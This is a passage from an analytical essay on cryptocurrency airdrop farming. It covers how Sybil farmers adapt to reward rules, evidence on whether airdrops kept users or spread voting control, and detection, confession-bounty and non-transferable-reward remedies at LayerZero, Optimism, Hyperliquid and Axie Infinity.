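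One reason may be that the bots learned to bid less aggressively. Over time, most came to raise their bids by 12.5 per cent, the minimum that the most common Ethereum software accepted, or by 15 per cent. Daian and colleagues prove that two bots can keep the bidding slow if each is ready to bid away the whole prize as soon as the other breaks the pattern. They do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly. Most of these auctions had only two bidders, and thousands of anonymous farmers would find it much harder to identify and punish a rival who farmed too much.

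Competition can also change which kinds of bot survive. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares bots on Base that look for a trade before sending a transaction with bots that repeatedly send transactions that search for a trade as they run. The second kind accounted for 23 per cent of arbitrage activity but 95 per cent of the spam. Higher minimum fees drove out those that found too few trades to pay for their failed attempts, which changed the population without requiring any bot to learn. New token launches temporarily revived the strategy.

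### How quickly farmers respond

Farmers often act before a rule exists. Transfers among Hop's reported accounts surged in December 2021 and January 2022, when there were only rumours and the announcement was months away. Luo and colleagues found that the average value of these transfers hardly changed during the surge.

They also studied 7,681 reported addresses, in 198 groups, that used LayerZero. After news of an airdrop in December 2023, chains of similar transfers within these groups became much more frequent, while the average transfer was far smaller than before or afterwards. The addresses averaged 129 transactions each. Farmers may have guessed that LayerZero would reward the number of transactions, and made smaller transfers so that they could make more of them with the same money. Or the surge may have included newcomers with less money. The published totals do not separate new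 accounts from old ones, so we cannot tell how much of the response came from newcomers and how much from existing farmers doing more.

The measurement is also less certain than at Hop. LayerZero's data did not show who received each transfer, so Luo and colleagues had to infer the chains from amounts and timing.

### Tools, guides and accounts for sale

By 2023 farming had become a business with its own suppliers. The Block's *'We made close to $1 million'* (2023) describes LEOresearch, a Russian farmer who turned to airdrops after Aptos, a blockchain project, held one in October 2022. LEOresearch built a team with researchers, software and managers, which reported earning close to $1 million. The team also sold 2,000 NFTs that gave buyers trial access to its research community. Alpha Drops, a website that began as a shared spreadsheet, published strategies for about 170 projects. According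 to ChainCatcher's *The History of Airdrop Competition*, professional studios offered classes in farming ZKsync.

Successful farmers who sell their methods risk creating competitors for the same pool, but a course or membership brings in money immediately, while an airdrop may never happen. The founder of Alpha Drops estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of projects would hold one. At those odds, a farmer who spreads effort evenly over many projects breaks even only if each successful airdrop pays roughly seven to ten times what the farmer spent on it. Selling guides moves some of this risk to the buyers. It also lowers the fixed cost of entry, which should make smaller rewards worth farming.

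Farmers can also buy false identities. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces a price index for fake account verifications on more than 500 platforms. The average price was $1.02 for WhatsApp, 10 cents for X and 8 cents for Facebook, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). The index does not show how many buyers are airdrop farmers, but it suggests that requiring a verified X account from every claimant may add little more than 10 cents to a farmer's cost per account.

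### Projects and farmers adapt to each other

So far the rule has stayed fixed while the population adapted to it. Darcy Allen's "Crypto airdrops: An evolutionary approach", as Luo and colleagues summarise it, describes projects and recipients both changing their strategies over time in response to each other. Projects introduce new designs, such as requiring people to complete tasks before claiming tokens or distributing tokens over several rounds, partly to discourage people who only want to sell.

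Designers imitate one another, as farmers do. After Hyperliquid, an exchange for crypto derivatives, held a successful airdrop in November 2024, more than half a dozen competitors copied its points system, according to DL News. Projects have increasingly tied airdrops to trading volume or deposits, so that people who pay more in fees can receive more tokens. This makes splitting less useful but brings back the incentive to pad volume. Some projects also copied Hop's list of Sybil addresses and excluded every address on it. Liu and Zhu call this inappropriate because the evidence against some of those addresses was weak.

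Farming is also easier when projects copy each other's criteria. Alpha Drops based its strategies mostly on earlier airdrops, particularly those with clear published checklists, and its founder said that projects tend to reward similar actions. If every project invented its own criteria, experience from earlier airdrops would help farmers much less. Keeping the criteria secret until after the qualifying period helps only insofar as they differ from those of earlier projects.

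### Does a crowd always find the exploit?

A crowd can find an exploit even when many of its members do not. In the example of the hundred farmers, somebody is almost certain to guess right but most guess wrong, which fits the 46 reported groups at Hop that would have lost money. Imitation can remove the crowd's advantage. If all hundred farmers follow the same guide, they make only one guess between them, and the chance that anyone is right falls back to 5 per cent.

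Some profitable opportunities attract little interest, as wash trading did on the NFT marketplace Rarible. One possible reason is that a small reward pool takes as much work to study as a large one, so it may not be worth the effort. People may also fear being excluded. A farmer called Auri, who used 100 wallets to qualify for Arbitrum's airdrop, told The Block that they focused on large projects because they thought small ones were more likely to look for and remove farmers.

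Expectations also matter. *Airdrop Games* models a system whose value depends on how many people take part, and finds both good and bad equilibria. In such a model, people may avoid a new network because they expect others to do the same, which leaves its tokens hardly worth farming.

So a population does not always find the exploit, but it is hard to say how often it fails, because most of the evidence comes from prominent programmes and from farmers who were reported. News coverage also favours successes, because a team that made close to $1 million is a better story than one that paid fees for a year and received nothing. Studies also define airdrop hunters inconsistently, which Li, Chen and Cai's *From Slang to Standards* identifies as a basic problem in research on detecting them.

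## Whether the gamed rewards still achieved their purpose

A project can achieve its aim despite paying farmers a great deal, and it can also miss its aim when hardly anyone games the rule. Uniswap's 2020 airdrop may have missed its aim despite little gaming. Few people had probably farmed it, because large airdrops to past users were still rare. Yet half of the recipients stopped using the exchange within a month and about 84 per cent within a year, according to figures cited in *TierDrop* (Yaish and Livshits, 2024). After two years, 93 per cent had sold all their tokens, according to Blockworks' *Hyperliquid could have the most valuable airdrop ever*.

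Whether this was a failure depends on what the airdrop was for. Projects usually have one or more of three purposes, and each needs its own measurement.

| Purpose | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attract users | People who start using the service | How many would have started without the airdrop |
| Keep users | Recipients still using the service months later | Similar users who received nothing |
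| Spread control | How many separate people hold votes and use them | The spread of votes without the airdrop |

Selling tokens bears directly only on the third purpose. Recipients who sell give up their votes, but they can go on using the service.

### What recipients did with their tokens

Messias and colleagues followed the tokens from nine airdrops, in most cases until October 2024. They identified exchange addresses by collecting public labels from blockchain data websites and by looking for addresses that received tokens from unusually many accounts, as exchanges do. Of the 3,569 addresses they found, 3,011 belonged to conventional exchanges such as Binance and 558 to exchanges that run on smart contracts. They then checked where each recipient first sent the new token.

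| Airdrop | Recipient addresses | Tokens sent to an exchange in the first transfer | Recipients who sent tokens to an exchange at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 65.75% | 76.55% |
| 1inch | 43,806 | 58.67% | 60.24% |
| Optimism (first round) | 160,603 | 48.21% | 61.12% |
| ENS | 102,824 | 46.74% | 52.24% |
| Uniswap | 221,087 | 43.69% | 53.77% |
| Tornado Cash | 5,474 | 33.71% | 53.91% |
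| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 28.64% | 40.36% |
| Arkham | 64,724 | 19.79% | 15.63% |
| dYdX | 72,870 | 13.56% | 22.48% |

Messias and colleagues write that recipients sold most of the tokens in this way, but the table shows this only for Lido and 1inch. Among recipients who did use an exchange, the median delay was less than a day in five of the airdrops and no more than about five days in the others.

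The highest figure, 65.75 per cent for Lido, a service for staking ether, is also the least reliable. Lido had only 516 claims, and one address received 18.79 per cent of the tokens. If that address sent its tokens straight to an exchange, it alone accounts for more than a quarter of Lido's figure.

A transfer to an exchange is not always a sale. The most common destination was Uniswap, where people can supply tokens as liquidity as well as sell them, and some people store tokens at a conventional exchange. The first-transfer figures also probably miss many sales. Exchanges often give each customer a separate deposit address, and a first transfer to an unlabelled one does not count as reaching an exchange. The Arbitrum, Arkham and dYdX tokens that reached an exchange typically took two transfers to get there.

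#### Do sellers farm, and do they leave?

Messias and colleagues attribute the selling largely to farmers, but their figures do not separate farmers from genuine users, who may also have good reason to sell.

They also conclude that most recipients lost interest, partly because the median time between a recipient's first and last transfer of the token was zero days in almost every airdrop. But this measures use of the token, not the service, and somebody can trade on Uniswap every day without moving Uniswap's token. Lido's recipients were the most likely to use an exchange, yet they kept moving the token the longest, with a median of 42.6 days.

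Selling tokens is easily confused with leaving the platform. Messias and colleagues cite a study of the exchange ParaSwap as finding that recipients sold 61 per cent of the tokens, but Yaish and Livshits cite the same study as finding that 61 per cent of recipients stopped using the platform.

Better evidence comes from *Spillover Effects of Airdrops*, a quasi-experiment on Axie Infinity. Recipients tended to sell their tokens immediately and often sold more than they had received. Even so, the airdrop increased engagement among recipients and nonrecipients. Nonrecipients became more active partly because they expected another airdrop, so some of this engagement may have been farming.

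### Arbitrum compared with its rivals

Messias and colleagues studied Arbitrum's March 2023 airdrop more closely by comparing Arbitrum with four other low-fee networks (Optimism, ZKsync Era, Immutable X and Polygon zkEVM) during 2023, using the 50 days before the airdrop as a baseline.

| Measure | Arbitrum after the airdrop | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active addresses | Stayed about 50% above the baseline | Lead over Optimism shrank from 2.6 to 1.83 times; ZKsync Era overtook Arbitrum after two months |
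| Transactions per address | Fell below 75% of the baseline | Optimism nearly matched Arbitrum's total transactions by the end of July |
| Total fees | Rose sharply, but briefly | Lead over Optimism shrank from 1.96 to 1.74 times |
| Total value locked | Rose by more than 50% and stayed there | The only measure with a lasting improvement, in the researchers' judgement |

Messias and colleagues conclude that the airdrop did not create lasting involvement, since total value locked (the combined value of the assets held on a network) grew as much on other networks without one. But this comparison is weaker because people had reason to expect airdrops on those networks too. Optimism had held one in 2022 and had reserved tokens for more. Many people expected one from ZKsync, including the farmer who staged the fake airdrop there that July. The data may therefore show that hope of a future airdrop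 attracts as much activity as an actual one.

The baseline is also a problem because many users were probably still farming during those 50 days, which would make any later decline look worse. The qualifying period had ended on 6 February, but users did not know this for most of that time. The fall in transactions per address is also compatible with growth in total transactions. If addresses rose by 50 per cent and each made 25 per cent fewer transactions, the total rose by about 12 per cent.

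The one clearly favourable result, the increase in total value locked, may be overstated. If the measure includes every asset on the network, it includes the new Arbitrum tokens. Recipients claimed about 1.09 billion of them, worth roughly $1.5 billion at the launch-day price, so some of the increase may be the airdropped tokens themselves. This would help explain why the value rose immediately, which surprised the researchers because deposits made at that point could not earn any of the reward.

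The researchers did some of the work while at Matter Labs, which develops ZKsync, a competitor of Arbitrum and one of the comparison networks. They disclose this and have published their data and scripts, so others can check the results.

Broader figures are a little more encouraging. The Defiant's *Vast Majority of Airdrops Lose Value in Three Months* summarises a 2025 report by DappRadar, an analytics firm, which found that activity typically settles 20 to 40 per cent above its earlier level within weeks. A lasting gain of that size would be a success for many marketing campaigns, although the article presents it as hype that fades. Without comparison projects, we cannot tell how much of the gain the airdrops caused.

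### When farmers are worth paying

*TierDrop*, which Yaish and Livshits also wrote at Matter Labs, argues that a platform can gain from paying farmers. The argument relies on network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

In their example, an established network charges 3 tokens per transaction and has four loyal users. A new network charges 2 and has no users. A fifth person is willing to use either, values a transaction at 3, and gains 1 for each other user on the same network. The established network is worth 3 − 3 + 4 = 4 to this person, and the new one is worth 3 − 2 + 0 = 1.

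The newcomer then offers 1.1 tokens to any account that supplies liquidity. A farmer opens four accounts and pays a fee of 1 token for each. The newcomer pays out 4.4 tokens and collects 4 in fees, so it loses 0.4. But the newcomer is now worth 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 to the fifth person, who therefore switches and pays a fee of 2. The newcomer ends up 1.6 tokens ahead, and the fifth person has a better network to use.

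This requires a farmer's account to be nearly as useful to other people as a real user's. If each of the four accounts adds less than 0.75, the fifth person stays with the established network and the newcomer loses 0.4 tokens.

In a later version of the work, Halaburda and colleagues set out three conditions for the argument:

- The rewarded action has to benefit other users regardless of whether the person who performs it stays. Liquidity, data and documentation can do this, whereas logins and wash trades often do not.
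- The project has to limit the total reward, for instance by dividing a fixed pool.
- The farmers' work has to bring in more revenue than it costs.

Farmers' work can be worse than honest users' and still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. In one of the paper's numerical examples, honest users charge 0.80 for a unit of useful activity and farmers charge 0.20 for a unit of the same quality. A platform that excludes farmers finds the activity too expensive and attracts 60 per cent of potential users, while one that admits farmers buys the activity and attracts everyone. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it explains why the share of rewards going to farmers is a poor measure of failure.

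It is harder to show that actual airdrops meet the conditions. Many of the reported farmers at Hop passed nearly the same sum from one account to the next. A project that rewards each account for such transfers pays for the same money many times, while other users benefit from it only once. The users attracted by the liquidity will also stay only if it remains after the airdrop or whatever it built lasts.

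*TierDrop* also contains the stronger result that a platform dividing a fixed pool earns most when it doesn't try to detect farmers. In that model, the platform collects everything farmers spend to qualify. Real farmers also pay others for software and fake identities, so tolerating them is more expensive for the platform than in the model.

Yaish and Livshits cite the growth in value locked on Arbitrum as evidence that airdrops can strengthen network effects. They also cite an estimate that nearly half of the addresses in its airdrop shared an owner with another address, and that almost 22 per cent belonged to clusters of 20 or more. If the growth was real, it happened despite heavy farming, or even because of it. But if much of the growth consisted of Arbitrum's own tokens, we can learn little from it about whether the farmers were useful.

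Competition weakens the argument further. In the example, the established network does nothing while the newcomer takes its potential customer. Hałaburda, Livshits and Yaish report in *Platform Building With Fake Consumers* that a monopolist can sometimes profit from farmers, but that two evenly matched platforms would spend their fee income on competing airdrops, so in equilibrium neither holds one. Most of the networks and exchanges that have used airdrops have close rivals.

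### Do rewards keep people?

The best evidence on retention comes from Optimism's fifth airdrop, in October 2024, which distributed 10.4 million OP tokens to about 54,700 addresses. Optimism's *Did OP Airdrop 5 Increase User Retention Rates?*, by its data team and Andy Hall of Stanford, analyses the airdrop using a method called regression discontinuity. Addresses whose activity earned them less than 50 OP received nothing. Optimism had not announced this threshold, so nobody could aim for it, and addresses just below it should closely resemble those just above. Any jump in later activity at the threshold is therefore probably an effect of the reward.

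Receiving 50 OP raised the retention rate by 4.2 percentage points over 30 days and by 2.8 points over 60. Optimism measured retention by how many days an address made a transaction. If the rates are shares of all the days in each period, the reward produced about 1.3 extra active days in the first 30 days and 0.4 in the next 30.

The effect was therefore real but small, and it faded quickly. It applies to addresses near the threshold, and large recipients may respond differently. Optimism had about 550 million OP left for future airdrops, and its analysts suspect some people stayed active hoping to qualify again. A project may be satisfied with that activity as long as it keeps funding airdrops.

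The same analysis examined seven bonuses for particular kinds of activity. A bonus for using at least seven networks in Optimism's group raised 30-day retention by 4.7 points, and one for taking part in a campaign called SuperFest raised it by 10 points. A bonus for frequent use appeared to lower retention by 7.1 points, which Optimism tentatively attributes to farmers who sold their tokens and left. The evidence that this bonus attracted the wrong people is weak, because the result has a p-value of 0.041 and seven independent tests have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one value below 0.05 by luck. The two positive results are much less likely to be due to chance.

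Other studies point in different directions, partly because they concern different kinds of participant:

- *Just Trading Opportunists?* (2026) examines more than 10 million contributions to open-source blockchain projects between 2015 and 2025. After airdrops of tokens that carry votes, the share of contributions from outsiders rose by 13 percentage points, with no sign of more self-serving behaviour. A share can also rise because insiders do less, but the result suggests that developers may respond differently from people who only make transactions.
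- *Operation Dumbo Drop* uses regression discontinuity to study a promotional airdrop before a token sale. It reports a 2.3-times increase in the probability that potential investors would buy, and finds that recipients stayed with the project for longer.
- *Quest Love* (2025) describes a loyalty programme that awarded points for completing tasks on a blockchain. Retention was extremely low, and users mostly responded to monetary rewards.

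### Hyperliquid: sold tokens and a busy exchange

Hyperliquid, the derivatives exchange whose points system competitors copied, gave away 31 per cent of its token supply in November 2024. On the day of the airdrop, Blockworks' *Hyperliquid’s HYPE airdrop breaks the mold* called it seemingly the most successful of the year so far. Judged by whether recipients kept their tokens, it failed. Hecquet (2026), in *86% of HYPE Airdrop Wallets Sold Everything. Was it a success?*, traced all 94,019 recipient wallets and found that 93.2 per cent of the tokens had left them.

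In July 2026, 11.8 per cent of the wallets had traded on Hyperliquid in the previous 30 days. These wallets had received 37.2 per cent of the tokens. They traded $45.5 billion in that month, and 319 of them accounted for 92 per cent of it. An exchange could be very pleased with this if it wanted active traders, but not if it wanted a broad community of owners. Hecquet, who runs a company that sells wallet alerts, draws much the same conclusion.

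He also argues that the recipients were not farmers who had moved on to another airdrop, because fewer than 1 per cent of their wallets ever traded on Lighter, a close rival. This is weak evidence, since a farmer can easily use a new wallet for the next airdrop.

It is less clear that the airdrop caused Hyperliquid's success. The pseudonymous trader myshterious reports in *Hyperliquid Is Still Sticky After All These Years* that after the rewards ended, daily users grew from about 10,000 to 80,000 and monthly volume grew about sixfold. Four rivals that also used points and airdrops lost 60 to 95 per cent of their volume as their rewards wound down. The trader credits the quality of the exchange, but has an interest in that conclusion because the trader's firm has invested heavily in Hyperliquid infrastructure. Still, the comparison with the four rivals makes it hard to credit the airdrop alone.

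Five per cent of users who joined before the airdrop, when they could still earn points, were active a year after joining, compared with 2.3 per cent of those who joined later. If farmers had dominated the early group, its retention would probably have been lower than the later group's. But early users may have been more committed traders, and the later group included 1.9 million new addresses.

Even the 200 mobile apps with the highest revenue keep only about 4 per cent of their users for a year, according to figures that myshterious cites, so Uniswap's loss of 84 per cent of its recipients does not prove that its airdrop failed. Those recipients had already used the exchange, so one would expect them to stay longer than people who had just installed an app. But nobody knows how many would have left without the tokens.

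### Did control spread?

Uniswap's airdrop gave voting tokens to more than 220,000 addresses, but few of the recipients seem to have voted with them. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examines Uniswap's votes from September 2020 to April 2022 and finds that the largest voter cast 46 per cent of the votes on average, with about 7 million tokens. This implies a typical turnout of around 15 million tokens, or 1.5 per cent of the total supply. The concentration of votes declined over the period but remained high.

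Such concentration is common. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studies organisations in which token holders vote on decisions. In 39 of them (81.3 per cent), the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Many organisations let holders delegate their votes to someone better informed, which can help small holders but also concentrates votes among fewer voters.

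Optimism used its second airdrop to reward people who had delegated their votes. According to *Did OP Airdrop 2 Increase Governance Engagement?*, delegation rose sharply once people learned of the reward scheme, and those who received larger rewards later delegated and voted more often. *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, which studies 1,025,787 wallets, attributes the initial rise to people hoping for future rewards.

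The airdrop therefore increased participation, but more delegation does not necessarily mean that control has spread. A holder who delegates to a well-known representative just to qualify for the next reward raises the participant count while giving a powerful voter more power. To find out whether control has spread, a project also has to check who received the delegated votes.

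## Detection, bounties and redesigned rewards, and how farmers responded

Projects have tried several ways of making farming less profitable, and each changes a different term in the farmer's calculation. From one more account, a farmer can expect to make

(1 − p)·s·r(M) − c

As before, r(M) is the reward for the measured activity and c is the cost of the account. p is the chance that the project detects the account and pays it nothing, and s is the fraction of the reward's value that the farmer can get by selling it.

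An account that earns $100 and costs $10 makes a $90 profit if nobody looks for farmers and the token sells freely. To remove that profit with a single remedy, a project would have to detect at least 90 per cent of such accounts, cut the resale value to 10 cents on the dollar, or raise the cost to $100. Because p and s multiply, milder measures work in combination. If the project catches half the accounts and the token loses half its value on resale, raising the cost to $25 is enough. The project can also change M so that people have to do something useful to earn the reward. Each remedy places some burden on honest users, and the size of that burden matters as much as how well the remedy deters farmers.

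### How detectors recognise a single owner

Someone who runs many accounts has to put money into each one for fees, and usually wants to take it out again. The ledger records both steps. Luo and colleagues searched the groups of addresses that users had reported to Hop and LayerZero for shared funding, sequential transfers (nearly the same sum passing from account to account within 30 minutes) and uniform activity.

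| Pattern | Hop, 150 groups | LayerZero, 198 groups |
|---|---|---|
| One address sent money to over 80% of the others | 83 groups | Not reported |
| One address received money from over 80% of the others | 46 groups | Not reported |
| Over half the addresses took part in sequential transfers | 74 groups | 161 groups (approximate) |
| Transaction counts at least 80% uniform | 100 groups, allowing a difference of 2 | A third of groups, allowing 5; nearly two thirds, allowing 10 |

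In 61 of the Hop groups, one address had funded every other member. Accounts varied more in the amounts they moved than in the number of transactions they made, especially at LayerZero.

The tolerances for Hop and LayerZero are not directly comparable, so the last row doesn't necessarily show that LayerZero's farmers varied their behaviour more. A difference of two transfers is generous at Hop, where an address needed only two to qualify. The LayerZero addresses averaged 129 transactions, so a difference of ten is less than 8 per cent.

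These figures describe only the reports that projects accepted. Luo and colleagues note that airdrop organisers treat the same patterns as strong evidence when they check a report, so a group without those patterns was less likely to enter the data. The figures do not measure how many farmers, or how many honest users, show these patterns.

Liu and Zhu first group accounts that did similar things in a similar order, then check whether money links the accounts in each group. They do not treat similar activity alone as proof, because many people may follow the same online tutorial. In one example, three accounts moved 0.9936, 1.0007, 0.9985 and 0.9985 tokens through Hop, in the same order and between the same networks, and all three belonged to a cluster around one account that acted as its treasury.

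Farmers already try to defeat both checks. Their bots insert random actions, and some farmers leave leftover tokens in each account to make it look ordinary. Liu and Zhu think that a farmer cannot randomise everything without losing track of the money. But a farmer can probably hide the link between accounts by funding each one from a conventional exchange, which also sends money to thousands of unrelated customers. Liu and Zhu remove exchange addresses from their graphs before searching.

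### The risk of accusing honest users

When farmers are a minority, even a detector with a low error rate can flag many honest users. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses data on 193,701 addresses from an airdrop connected with Binance, 23,240 of them labelled "Sybil". Suppose a detector caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 20,916 Sybil addresses and 8,523 honest ones, so 29 per cent of the flagged addresses would be honest.

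Some of the labels may also be wrong. The study counts a suspected address as a Sybil if its owner did not appeal or lost the appeal, but an honest owner might never have heard about the accusation, or might have thought the reward too small to argue over. A model trained on these labels will learn to repeat any such mistakes. The study also drops addresses that were active for more than a year, 2.6 per cent of the data, on the grounds that farmers tend to abandon addresses to avoid detection. A patient farmer could exploit such a rule by keeping accounts active for longer.

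Simple filters can catch ordinary behaviour. The first pass in Flipside's *Finding LayerZero Sybil Clusters* selects addresses that made one to five transactions, all within 24 hours, worth more than $1,000 in total and through fewer than three contracts. Someone who moved their savings to another network one afternoon would match. Flipside then narrows the selection by comparing timing and contract use across addresses, so matching the filter alone does not put someone on a final list.

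A project can publish its test so that people can contest such judgements, but farmers can then avoid it. If the project keeps the test secret, an honest user cannot show where the test went wrong. Projects usually compromise by recording everyone's activity on a certain date (a snapshot) and publishing the test afterwards, since nobody can change their past transactions.

### LayerZero's offer to farmers and informers

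LayerZero took its snapshot on 1 May 2024. Two days later, it offered to let farmers keep 15 per cent of the tokens their Sybil addresses were due to receive if they reported those addresses by 17 May. LayerZero would then publish a list of the other Sybil addresses it had found, which would get nothing. After that, informers could report addresses that were not on the list and earn 10 per cent of each one's intended allocation. Owners confessed by signing a message from every address, and LayerZero provided a tool for those with too many to sign by hand.

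#### When confessing pays

Let R be the allocation due to an address. Its owner has already spent the money on farming, so that cost makes no difference. Confessing brings 0.15R, while staying silent brings R with probability 1 − p. Confessing is at least as good if

0.15R ≥ (1 − p)R, or p ≥ 0.85

Here p is the farmer's own estimate of the chance of detection. The threshold is lower for farmers who dislike risk. A farmer whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the payout would confess at about 61 per cent, because the square root of 0.15 is about 0.39, and 1 − 0.39 = 0.61.

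Luo and colleagues add that one farmer's confession can expose others. In their model,

p = p₀ + φΣ

where p₀ is the chance of detection if nobody confesses, Σ is the fraction of farmers who confess, and φ measures how much confessions help the project to find the rest. LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, expected such an effect. According to ForkLog (2024), Pellegrino said on 13 May that the confessions would be extremely useful for identifying people with the same software or similar methods.

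An invented example shows how confessions can spread. Ten farmers estimate their chances of detection at 86 per cent, 84 per cent and so on, down to 68 per cent. The first confesses. If each confession raises the others' estimates by three percentage points, the second farmer's rises to 87 per cent, the third's to 88, and eventually all ten confess. If each confession adds only one point, the second farmer reaches 85 per cent, which is just enough to confess, but the third reaches only 84 and stays silent, as do the other seven.

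When all farmers are equally exposed, there may be two stable outcomes, one where nobody confesses and one where everyone does. With p₀ at 60 per cent and φ at 40 per cent, a farmer wants to confess only once more than 62.5 per cent of the others have. A project therefore has a reason to tell farmers that many others are coming forward. Pellegrino gave a figure of up to 100,000 addresses with four days left to confess.

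Luo and colleagues also derive a formula for the best share to offer. It implies that the more a project values reducing undetected Sybils, the less it should pay them to confess, which is hard to accept.

Confessions are also less reliable than Pellegrino assumed when he called them a "confirmed dataset", because an honest user who is at least 85 per cent sure of being wrongly flagged does better by confessing too. LayerZero's loose definition of Sybil activity made such fears more likely. It included the use of certain popular apps and ended with "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil."

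#### How many confessed

LayerZero worked with Nansen and Chaos Labs to find suspected Sybil addresses. They first flagged more than two million, then tightened their criteria to avoid accusing legitimate users, according to Qureshi in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*. The published list had 803,093 addresses, according to Adebajo in *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters*. The team therefore left out about 60 per cent of the addresses it had first flagged, either because it no longer suspected them or because it did not trust the evidence enough to publish them.

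The list included the self-reported addresses, so if the final number of confessions was close to 100,000, roughly one in eight addresses on the list were self-reported. The reporting condition implies that the owners of the other addresses thought their chance of detection was below 85 per cent, and they were wrong. But some may not have considered themselves Sybils, or may have expected an allocation so small that keeping 15 per cent of it was not worth the trouble.

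#### A flood of accusations

The bounty programme opened on 18 May. The LayerZero Foundation required each report to name at least 20 addresses and explain a method that was easy to verify and unlikely to misclassify real users. It paid only the first eligible reporter of each address. Within hours, the team received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). Pellegrino compared the situation to a war zone and paused submissions for "a day or two". Some of the accused asked GitHub, the website that hosted the reports, to remove their accusers' accounts for posting false information. However, accusers could open a new account and post another list.

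The flood is not surprising, since a false report cost little more than the time it took to write and might be worth a lot. Pellegrino proposed a bond of 0.02 ether, about $60, for each report. If a report earns B when the project accepts it and the informer loses a bond b when the project rejects it, reporting pays if the chance of acceptance is above

b/(B + b)

Suppose each reported address is due 25 ZRO, LayerZero's token, at a price of $4.40, and the informer receives 10 per cent of that. A report on 20 addresses then earns $220, and a $60 bond deters informers who think their chance of success is below about 21 per cent. A report on 1,000 addresses earns $11,000, and the same bond deters only those who think their chance is below about 0.5 per cent. A flat bond is therefore weakest against the longest lists, which can harm the most people. A bond for each address would correct this,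 but careful informers would also lose more money when a reviewer wrongly rejected their report.

The size of the bounty also matters. If informers had earned 20 per cent, a farmer could have made more by skipping the confession, waiting for the second phase and reporting their own addresses under another name. At 10 per cent, confessing paid better, but farmers whose addresses had not appeared on the list could still report themselves this way as a fallback.

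#### The final totals

Qureshi reports in *ZRO Trades At $1.1B Market Cap After LayerZero Launches Claims* that 1.28 million of the nearly six million addresses that had used LayerZero qualified for the airdrop, and that the project excluded roughly one million suspected Sybils. A LayerZero Foundation text, which Zhu compiled for Golden Finance, states that the campaign kept about 10 million ZRO from going to Sybil addresses. That is 1 per cent of the total supply, and was worth around $44 million at the price shortly after launch. The whole airdrop made 85 million ZRO available.

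The number of excluded addresses probably exaggerates what LayerZero saved. In the main part of the airdrop, every successful address received at least 25 ZRO, so 10 million ZRO would have covered no more than 400,000 addresses. Some of the others may have qualified for smaller grants, as low as 5 ZRO, through partner projects. But several hundred thousand of the excluded addresses would probably have received nothing anyway.

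In *The LayerZero ZRO Airdrop Rundown*, Bankless doubts that Sybils accounted for such a small part of the eligible activity. If that is right, many farmers were paid in full. Still, the campaign was cheap for its size, because the bounties would have come to 1 million ZRO even if informers had found every address behind the 10 million ZRO.

Daily messages on LayerZero fell from 348,000 on the day before the snapshot to 31,000 on 17 June. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) attributes the drop to Sybils leaving. They probably did leave, but the snapshot alone could explain the drop, because farmers no longer had an obvious reason to send messages once the qualifying period ended. Daily messages returned to about 300,000 in the week of the token launch, possibly because recipients were moving their new tokens between networks.

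### Paying for something harder to fake

LayerZero also changed its proxy, basing the main part of the airdrop on the fees each address had paid, which cost farmers real money. It gave less weight to activity it considered worthless. For transactions below $1 and transfers of nearly worthless NFTs, the reduction was 80 per cent according to the Foundation and 50 per cent according to Bankless. Either way, farmers who had bridged a single cent back and forth earned much less than they had hoped.

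Honest users lose little from a rule like this, since few of them need to send less than a dollar between blockchains. But once farmers know about the rule, they can easily get round it by sending $1.01, and they get most of that back when they return the money.

The minimum of 25 ZRO, worth about $110 at launch, weakened the link between rewards and fees because an address that barely qualified received it however little it had paid. A farmer with several such addresses therefore received more than someone who had paid the same total from one. LayerZero presumably wanted to give small users something worth claiming, but the minimum had the same side effect as Hop's cap.

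### Rewards that lose value when sold

Axie Infinity has tried to make its rewards less valuable to people who only want to sell them. According to the game's blog, a developer at Sky Mavis said the team had for years spent "enormous dev effort on cat-and-mouse bot detection". Sky Mavis ended SLP rewards in its battle game in January 2026, and then stopped paying players in ordinary AXS. Players now receive bonded AXS (bAXS), which is worth the same as AXS when spent in the game but cannot be transferred to another account. To sell it, they must first convert it to AXS and pay a fee that depends on their reputation in the game.

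If the fee takes a fraction t, then s in the farmer's calculation falls to 1 − t. A bot that earns $5 worth of bAXS a month and costs $1 to run would lose money only if the fee exceeded 80 per cent. A player who wants to breed Axies can spend the whole $5 without paying the fee, so this remedy costs people who enjoy the game unusually little.

Giving collectors better conversion rates reduces the income of people who play to earn a living. A scholar who borrows Axies and sells everything they earn looks much like a bot, because both own little and withdraw money. According to a later Axie Infinity post, one of the game's co-founders said that scholars would need to "graduate" into collectors to get the best rates. That makes sense if the reward is for committed customers, but it largely abandons the earlier mission of giving players economic opportunities.

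#### Reputation as the next proxy

The fee depends on a player's Axie Score, which gives farmers another rule to study. According to Axie Infinity's *Axie Score*, players collect badges in four categories: playing well, contributing revenue to the treasury, taking part in the community and owning a variety of Axie assets. Players in each category share a fixed pool of points in proportion to their badge scores. In the example given, someone with 2,000 of the 180,000 badge points in a category worth 30 million points receives about 333,000. A player's total determines their percentile, which determines their rank.

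This discourages splitting better than most airdrop rules do. Spreading badges over ten accounts leaves all ten with low ranks and high fees. A farmer also cannot build up one reputable account and send the bots' earnings through it, because bAXS cannot be transferred between accounts.

Farmers could still avoid the conversion fee by spending bAXS on breeding and then selling the young Axies. This will not earn much while Axies remain so cheap and plentiful. But Sky Mavis hopes to let players use bAXS to buy Axies on the marketplace, which would make it easier to turn rewards into something they can sell. A farmer could also sell a whole account by handing over its private key, though the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

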